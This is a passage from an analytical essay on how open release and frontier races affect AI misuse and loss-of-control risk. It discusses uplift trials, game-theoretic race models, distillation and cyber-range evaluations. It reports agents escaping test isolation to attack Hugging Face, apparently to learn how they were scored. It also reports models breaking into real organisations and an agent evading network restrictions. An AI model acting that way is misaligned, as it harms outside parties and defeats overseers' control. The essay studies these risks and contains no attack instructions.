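Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes the most recent human trial. The small trial tested whether Reflection's new model, Beam, gives a novice more help than Moonshot's Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. It therefore compared Beam with an open model that anyone could already download, rather than with the internet alone. The trial doesn't settle the matter, because it involved no laboratory work and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection says that it is conducting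 laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Hackers and terrorists

Evidence about cyberattacks comes from real attackers rather than volunteers. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. This shows that attackers do use models whose weights are public, and that the chance of an attempt is well above zero. It doesn't show how much the model helped, since the hackers might have attacked the same organisations without it. They might also have used DeepSeek through a hosted service, so the attacks aren't clear evidence about open weights as distinct from cheap, capable AI in general.

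Hosted models have helped violent groups as well. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* carried that finding alongside a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said it had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. The interviewer considers these gains incremental and says that none of the cases has reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. These accounts are recollections, so they are better evidence that the group used AI than of how many more people it killed as a result.

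Others doubt that AI will change terrorism much. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical. This is a good reason to expect few attempts at attacks as difficult as those using biological weapons. But the spread of AI makes it cheap and easy to adapt too, so the historical pattern is less reassuring about attacks that need only a laptop.

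There is no data yet from a mass-casualty attack that depended on AI, so researchers have turned to forecasting the most severe cases. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) assumes that such an attack has happened and works back to the decisions by developers, distributors and governments that could have allowed it. It counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained the approach in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

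Casper expects the model behind the first major event to be either an open-weight one or a hosted one with poor safeguards. He thinks a provider can make a hosted model very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse by using every available layer of protection, from the model's own refusals to the monitoring of users. If he is right, the number of users is a poor measure of misuse risk, because a well-guarded service with 700 million users could add less risk than a badly guarded one with a few thousand.

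### Does cyber ability help attackers or defenders more?

The spread of AI gives attackers and defenders the same tools. If defenders benefit more, spreading cyber capabilities could reduce the harm from cyberattacks.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help cyber defenders in the long run. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Windows on Theory, he argues that software is insecure largely because security costs money. Companies would rather pay programmers to add features than to fix bugs, and hospitals and city halls can't afford people to install every patch and watch their networks all night. If AI makes programming and monitoring very cheap, both obstacles shrink. Barak accepts that attackers may gain a short-term advantage by adopting AI sooner, but he concludes that policy should put at least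 as much effort into speeding up defenders as into blocking attackers.

Rescorla thinks that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. Attackers and defenders can find the same flaws with similar tools, but an attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has to write a patch and get it installed everywhere. Mozilla is the encouraging exception, having used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. But Rescorla points out that Mozilla had early access to Mythos, so it could look for flaws before attackers had the same tool, and most organisations had no such head start.

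Barak and Rescorla disagree less than their headline positions suggest. Both think attackers may do better at first, and both want AI to make software more secure. They differ on how long any early advantage for attackers would last and how much of the world's old software people will repair. Rescorla suggests using AI to rewrite vulnerable programs in safer languages, which used to be too expensive, but he adds that engineers would struggle to review so much new code. A release that reaches everyone on the same day is therefore worse for defenders than one that reaches them first, even if Barak is right about the long-run balance between attack and defense.

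Defenders have sometimes depended on open weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models. Safety restrictions meant to deny help to attackers stopped those models from examining some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall reports.

Barak is less sure of the balance between attackers and defenders in biology, since attackers face physical obstacles, but defenders need vaccines, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks, which take longer to provide than a software patch. He sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous biological questions as a way to gain time to build those defences.

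### Did anyone lose a safeguard?

Krikorian gives another argument against linking the spread of AI to misuse risk. A company can revoke access only for its own customers, so he argues that this power was never any use against the people Dario Amodei fears, who "were never customers". On this view, an open release removes a safeguard that was not protecting anyone.

Some of these people, however, were customers of AI companies. The GTG-1002 operators worked through Anthropic's Claude Code, and the former Boko Haram members described using major frontier systems. A provider that monitors its service well can catch people like these. Krikorian's point is stronger once an attacker can download an open model that does the job equally well, because closing an account then just sends the attacker elsewhere. Revoking access is therefore most useful while open models lag behind closed ones, and it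 becomes less useful as that lag shrinks.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a related objection in Hall's article. He argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers will do little to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable ones. Toner agrees that preventing the spread indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive. But she values delays of months or years because governments can use them to strengthen defences, an idea she calls the adaptation buffer. Stoica's objection is hard to answer if only American companies hold back, but weaker if Chinese companies, which release the most capable open models, do the same.

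### How much depends on the form of release

In August 2026 Webster argued that Beijing could at any time stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights, and that it evidently did not consider the existing releases an unacceptable risk. Open models had brought China foreign users, goodwill and a way to undercut American companies on price. Webster thought the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might eventually change the government's mind.

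In October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. Ding and Anderson report that around the same time, Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after reviewing the model and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

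These choices affect different factors in misuse risk. Alibaba kept control of its full model, so it can still filter requests and close accounts while people abroad continue to use the service. Tencent and Moonshot tried to reduce how much each copy helps an attacker. Z.AI's warnings reduce the harm from an attack by giving likely victims time to prepare. All four companies continued to spread AI, so a measure of adoption might not show these differences.

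Moonshot's results show that a company may achieve little by removing dangerous material from its training data. According to Colville, its team removed cyber-related data and estimated that this lowered the model's ability by 9.5 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81 on Moonshot's own cybersecurity benchmark, up from its predecessor's 33. The team attributed this to better coding data, which had improved the model's cyber skills along with everything else. If the 9.5 points refer to the same benchmark, removing the data reduced the model's gain by about a sixth.

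The testing firm Artificial Analysis also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks and that it refused no questions on safety grounds. Moonshot defends the release by saying it gives more people access to defensive tools, which is Barak's argument applied to open weights. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of dangerous abilities but does not stop it as long as general coding ability keeps improving.

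DeepSeek has since adopted a three-tier policy for releasing model weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (4 December 2026). The company applies the tiers separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It may release the weights of a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in that area. A model that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, protective measures and approval. For a model at the global frontier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin below its red lines before it publishes the weights. It must also test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service, since downloaded models will not have them.

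The policy is stricter than publishing everything, but its lowest tier has a weakness because it measures a new model against what is already public, as Reflection's trial of Beam against Kimi K3 did. When a rival releases a stronger open model, DeepSeek could then publish a model without the extra approval it would have needed a month earlier. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, even as attackers gain access to increasingly capable models.

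## How a frontier race raises loss-of-control risk

Premise 2 of the mapping is that racing makes developers less careful with the most capable systems. Precautions take time and money that could otherwise go toward making a system more capable, so a developer that fears losing will take fewer of them. Formal models of this trade-off help show when racing is dangerous and when it isn't.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

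*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) proposed the model that later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which the model assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

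Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, teams are so close in skill that dropping precautions can decide the race.

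Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own. The chance of disaster with n teams depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | Formula holds while |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 − µ/(en) | µ < en |
| Only its own capability | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | µ < en − e + 1 |
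| Every team's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | µ < e |

The formula in the top row comes from setting a team's gain from cutting safety equal to its loss. Suppose a team lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, cutting safety never benefits the team and the risk is zero. In the other two cases the risk keeps falling as µ rises but does not reach zero.

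Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, A wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each knows only its own, each sets its safety at half its capability. A wins again, with a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 percent chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, A lowers its safety just enough that B can't beat it. B could score at most 0.5, by taking no precautions, so A matches that score with a safety level of 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

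When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability had been 0.2, A's safety level would have been 0.6 and the chance of disaster 40 percent. If B's capability had been 0.75, the chance of disaster would have been 95 percent.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to four cases, averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

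| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this table, extra teams make disaster more likely and lower hostility makes it less likely. Armstrong and colleagues consider it surprising that the risk is higher when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. They also find that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

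The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, any team can be completely safe if it accepts a lower score, so disasters happen only because a team cut corners. The model leaves out careful developers that don't know how to control their systems. It also doesn't specify the kind of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues have in mind an AI with values incompatible with human ones, which is close to misalignment, but the formulas would fit any harm that the winner's haste causes.

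### How much a small lead matters

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, although research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the weaker of two states win sometimes. State A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × A's lead)), where A's lead is its score minus its rival's and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, A wins about 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and about 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

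Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Fear of an imagined rival can also drive a race. They cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

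They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's conduct affects safety, because each side then benefits from the other's safety work and does too little of its own. This probably fits AI better, since a laboratory in second place also runs powerful systems that its staff could lose control of.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or wait until it understands the technology better. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both.

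In this model, the risk can fall when the laggard catches up, if the two states are highly hostile and the laggard is already fairly close. A laggard in that position will gamble on a technology it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner, whereas a runner level with the leader has less reason to cheat and one far behind gives up. If hostility is only moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by gambling, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a clear gap is safer than a close race. Greater hostility never lowers the risk in this model.

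Progress on safety can also raise the total risk. If the most powerful version becomes somewhat less dangerous, a state that would have held it back may deploy it, and its rival may follow. Each further improvement reduces the total risk only once safety has passed a certain level.

These models therefore have conflicting implications for how to treat a hostile rival that is close behind. When capabilities are public, Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that holding the rival back makes the leader more careful. In the GovAI model, holding the rival back may keep it desperate. Both models also leave out the most dangerous kind of hostility, in which a government would rather suffer a disaster than see its rival win. Cold War slogans such as "Better dead than Red" suggest that some people reason that way. The disasters in the GovAI model include accidental nuclear war and terrorists acquiring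 a weapon, so not all of its risk is loss of control.

### What hurry takes away

The models assume that developing AI faster makes it less safe. Three papers on races to AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) offer possible explanations.

Racing raises loss-of-control risk most simply by leaving less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) supposes that a race doubles the speed of development. Safety researchers then have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability, so they have learned less by the time stronger ones arrive. Competing developers also have reason to devote more of their staff and AI labor to improving capabilities.

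Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing capability progress also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously, but a slower developer would reach the same models and have longer to work with each one. They add that better models do little to speed up legislation, treaties and public debate. Their halving example is weaker if AI systems come to do most of the safety research. Progress would then depend heavily on how much computing power a developer gave to that research, and a developer that gave it plenty could learn more in six months than one that gave it little would learn in twelve.

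A race also makes it harder for a developer to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range it knows how to handle. Safety research widens the range, tests show how close the system is to the limit, and restraint keeps the system within the range. Without restraint, the tests lose much of their value. A laboratory may learn that its next model is unsafe and still release it because a competitor is about to release one.

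Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. On this view, a race makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, loss of control is worse and more likely. It is worse because the escaped system could defeat a great power's armed forces. It is more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to leap ahead very quickly, since gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. A method for controlling today's system might then soon fail on its successor.

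The argument is conditional on a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A reader who expects AI to improve gradually can reject the conclusion, but must then also reject the main reason for racing. The argument applies less to a state that races for commercial advantage or prestige, because such a state need not expect a sudden leap.

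*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing also raises loss-of-control risk by giving states reason to keep their work secret. Secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety. The paper adds that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, because even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

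Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the 2026 paper, and each later paper draws on the earlier ones, so these papers do not independently confirm one another. They describe plausible incentives, but none measures how much safety work a laboratory drops when a competitor gets close.

### Whether a state would race knowing the danger

Many supporters of racing accept that it is dangerous but consider it unavoidable. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In a trust dilemma, inspections that let each side check on the other can be enough to prevent a race.

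They also show how a government could rationally accept an enormous danger. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they don't, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about its own survival treats these outcomes as equally bad, so it races. But the 20 percent depends on what China does, and an agreement that brought it below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

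Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work through a similar case with payoffs. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. For instance, a rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. With these changes, a state that races alone gets no more than it would if neither raced.

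Even with these payoffs, a state whose rival races does better by racing too, getting 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They also say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the table can't show how close the decision is.

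The dispute therefore depends partly on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt it. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. They worry that talk of a race could start one. Even if they are right about China, companies would still compete with each other, and premise 2 also covers that.

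### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about the July breach of Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of hacking ability in which they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them and were less interested in stealing the answers.

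Other competing laboratories had incidents too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, in incidents going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Google and Meta have also disclosed breaches. According to Press Trust of India, on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

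No study shows that racing caused any of these incidents. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards, but they do not attribute the incidents to competition.

Poor engineering is a rival explanation, and it fits the account of Anthropic's incidents well because the company had set up the tests wrongly. A laboratory with no competitors could make the same mistake. Several of the incidents also happened while developers were testing for dangerous abilities, a precaution that a company racing recklessly would probably skip.

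But hurry is a common cause of bad engineering, so both explanations could be true. Racing could also contribute even if no one cuts corners, if capable agents arrive before engineers have learned to contain them. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence the public lacks, such as records of staff skipping checks to meet a release date, or incident rates from laboratories under different amounts of pressure. A raw count of incidents is a poor substitute because it also rises when a company tests more or reports more honestly.

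### Pauses while competing

Competition does not always drive out caution, since several leading laboratories slowed down in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused further work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

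A supporter of premise 2 can answer that most of these measures came after something had already gone wrong. The August pauses were also short, and the two companies slowed down at around the same time, so neither may have fallen far behind the other. That would fit the models, in which a developer gives up less by being cautious when its rivals are cautious too. The shelved release is harder to explain this way, since OpenAI gave up a product because of its own tests. Premise 2 is still consistent with this evidence, because it is only the claim that competition reduces care, and nobody knows how long the pauses would have lasted without competitors.

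### Whether speed gets through the danger sooner

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in *Racing toward clarity* (2025) that faster development could make relations between states more stable by shortening the period when nobody is sure who has AGI or what it can do. Governments may misjudge one another during that period, and a shorter one gives them fewer chances to start a war by mistake.

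The argument is sound for dangers that grow with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between these risks and risks that come from a transition itself. Sitting in a minefield gets more dangerous the longer it lasts, but crossing one is safer at a slow pace. Ambiguity between governments is like sitting in the minefield, while loss of control is mostly like crossing it, because the risk depends on how much developers understand about a system when they build it.

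Kreps's argument is therefore a reason to accept some loss-of-control risk in exchange for a lower risk of war, but it does not show that racing leaves loss-of-control risk unchanged. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a race would make clear who would win a war. They argue that AI capabilities are hard to count and measure, so two governments could each still believe they would win.

### Whether a lead makes room to slow down

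Some people who fear loss of control still want their own side to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it to get safety right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei likewise treats a lead over China as room to slow down, and he calls for the industry to coordinate its pace. Armstrong and colleagues similarly derive that when capabilities are public, a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions.

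Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan needs several things to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Washington would then have to impose its safety rules on Beijing without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want those rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the lead might not exist at all. China would be least likely to attack if it thought it could win, so the race would have to be close.

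Zilan Qian made a more psychological objection in ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, arguing that no lead will feel large enough to justify slowing down. In the models, the leader chooses its precautions based on a lead it can measure, but real governments have to guess. Officials who slow down by mistake may lose the race and take the blame, but if they hurry by mistake, they may never find out how close the danger was.

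A lead is also hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so one theft could erase an apparent one-year lead. A government that knows this has reason to treat any lead as smaller than it looks.

The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against Qian's view, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without being far ahead of each other. But those pauses lasted weeks. Amodei's argument depends on a leader giving up months of advantage before anything has gone wrong, which no laboratory or government has yet done.

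## How a frontier race also raises misuse risk

An attacker who uses AI next year will often rely on an ability that only a few leading laboratories have today. Racing therefore affects misuse even when the racers guard their models well, because it changes how soon a dangerous ability appears and how long everyone else has to prepare. It also gives followers better models to copy or steal. The racers also get the strongest systems first and may use them to do harm. Premise 3 of the mapping, that racing adds little to misuse risk, holds only if all these effects are small.

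### Less time to prepare

Defenders know during the capability lag what attackers will soon be able to do, so Toner treats the lag as an adaptation buffer. She suggests some ways to use it against hackers and engineered diseases, most of which need no AI, though she stresses that she is no expert in either field. A government could help the operators of power grids and water systems rework their security against hackers. It could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To guard against engineered diseases, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses.

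*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. It describes a chain in which developers create an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three links. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

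All of these measures take time. Somebody has to notice the threat, choose a response and get many organisations to adopt it, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. The period in which attackers have an ability and defenders are not ready for it is roughly:

months of exposure = time defences need − (warning before the ability appears + capability lag)

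Here the time defences need is measured from the first warning. A negative result means the defences are ready early. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented example | Time defences need | Warning | Capability lag | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 24 months | 10 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Race, with less warning | 24 months | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Race, with less warning and a copied model | 24 months | 4 months | 6 months | 14 months |

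In the second row, the developers keep the ability to themselves for as long as in the first. Exposure still quadruples, because they reach the ability six months closer to the first warning.

A race raises misuse risk if it shortens the time between the warning about a dangerous capability and that capability's spread, and it probably does. Simply moving every date forward by a year would leave exposure unchanged. Much of the warning comes from tests on existing models, which give less notice if the next model arrives sooner. Many defences also follow schedules that a race doesn't change. For example, a hospital that replaces its old computers every seven years won't replace them sooner because two laboratories are competing.

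Threats can also arrive faster than defenders can respond. Suppose one team of defenders needs 12 months for each new threat, and each threat spreads 12 months after the first warning. With one warning a year, the team always finishes just in time. With one every six months, the second defence is six months late and the third is a year late. Toner similarly says she does not like the world's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. She also concedes that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

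Faster progress also helps defenders, so a race might shorten the time defences need, which is the first term of the formula. In the invented example, AI would have to cut that time from 24 months to 18 just to make up for the lost warning. A cut that large is plausible for software flaws, but much less so for vaccine factories or power station control systems.

### Copied and stolen models

The third row of the table adds a rival that copies the leading model and so halves the lag. Something like this is already happening through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of collecting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models against the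 providers' terms. The agencies consider this the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes their development "significantly shorter".

According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, researchers think Chinese AI is about three to six months behind the best American models, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. If Khan is right, copying saves Chinese developers about three to six months, and the proportions in the third row of the table are about right. But this is one expert's estimate, and nobody can observe how large the gap would be without distillation.

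Distillation cannot reproduce everything that a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carried the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents. A smaller model saves manufacturers money, and it may be enough for an attacker, since an attack may need only one skill and a small group can afford the hardware to run a small model.

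A provider whose model refuses dangerous questions at least withholds the dangerous answers from anyone training a copy on its output. This may not help much, since better coding data made Kimi K3.1 Pro better at hacking despite Moonshot's filtering. Someone who collects only harmless programming examples may still copy much of the harmful skill.

Hindustan Times compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat and slows down when it does. If the comparison is right, when American developers speed up, Chinese open-weight models also match them sooner. The comparison is probably too simple, because Chinese companies have plenty of talent and make their own discoveries. But ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, offers some support for it. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation and acknowledged that it was falling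 behind as a result.

Competition for customers also makes copying harder to stop. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Its countermeasures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent, but they may cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, and it doubts they will work for long. A developer that needs every dollar to stay in the race has a reason not to accept that loss. Anthropic did accept it, so developers can resist the pressure, and if others follow, the lag may grow towards the figure Khan has in mind.

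Theft would shorten the lag far more, because the thief gets the whole model at once. Bernardi and colleagues mention Meta's Llama, which leaked online in 2023 a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights from 2025 or 2026, although a victim might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet. The effect on misuse would depend on the thief. An intelligence service would probably keep the model for itself, which would add one state to those with the strongest systems without giving terrorists access. If a criminal posted the weights online, anyone with the hardware could run the model that day, with no adaptation buffer.

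### When the racers are the attackers

So far, the people who misused AI were outsiders who got it from someone else, but the governments and companies in a race have it first.

Richard Ngo argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A closed frontier could therefore keep a model away from every terrorist and still leave it with the people who have laboratories, materials and trained staff. Musheno's example of the uranium programme that lacks only an explanation is a similar case. Ngo's claim is a judgement about history, and he does not show that any state is now using AI to build such weapons. State use of AI for spying is better documented. The state-backed operators of GTG-1002 used an American company's model, and the company noticed them. If they had used their own government's model, no outside provider would have been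 watching.

Boaz Barak worries that a small group could use AI to take over a democracy. An authoritarian leader today needs thousands of officials, and some will refuse, leak documents or resign. On the blog Windows on Theory, Barak imagines AI tax inspectors that would do none of these things when a government sent them after its opponents. He thinks the danger is real because lawmakers wrote the existing limits on government without AI in mind, and because legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive. The few people with access to the most advanced models may also gain a strong political advantage.

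Some developers hope to train models that would refuse to take part in a power grab. Barak considers this a poor safeguard. A model inside a classified system has little outside information, so it often can't tell whether its task is part of a plot, and officials will press for versions that refuse less. He would rather give strong AI to the people who watch the government, including the press and ordinary citizens.

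Barak treats concentration of power as a separate danger from misuse, but a deliberate takeover is also misuse, because somebody intends the harm. The owners of AI slowly coming to hold all the wealth would be misuse only if somebody planned it.

How much racing adds to misuse risk depends on who is racing. Barak wants the United States to keep its lead over China, but he opposes measures that reduce competition between AI companies, because a monopoly would leave power in fewer hands. In this respect, rival companies that sell to the public are safer than one secret state project. His most alarming scenario begins when a terrorist attack involving AI leads Washington to stop the general release of new models, so that only laboratories and security agencies can use the best systems. China abandons open models and starts its own secret programme, each side grows afraid of the other, and one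 strikes first while it believes it is ahead. Barak offers this as an illustration of how things might go wrong, and it requires several bad decisions. Still, it is one way a closed race could lead to the deliberate use of AI in war, even if no terrorist ever obtains a leading model.

### What the strongest models can do to a network

The best measurements of the capabilities that racing developers hold concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models, partly by having them attack simulated company networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, The Last Ones, in April 2026. The simulated network is small and weakly defended. Security professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete the attack, and Mythos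 Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

AISI then built a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The models had to take administrative control of the part of a fictional company's network that held its research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) and *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) report the results.

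| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
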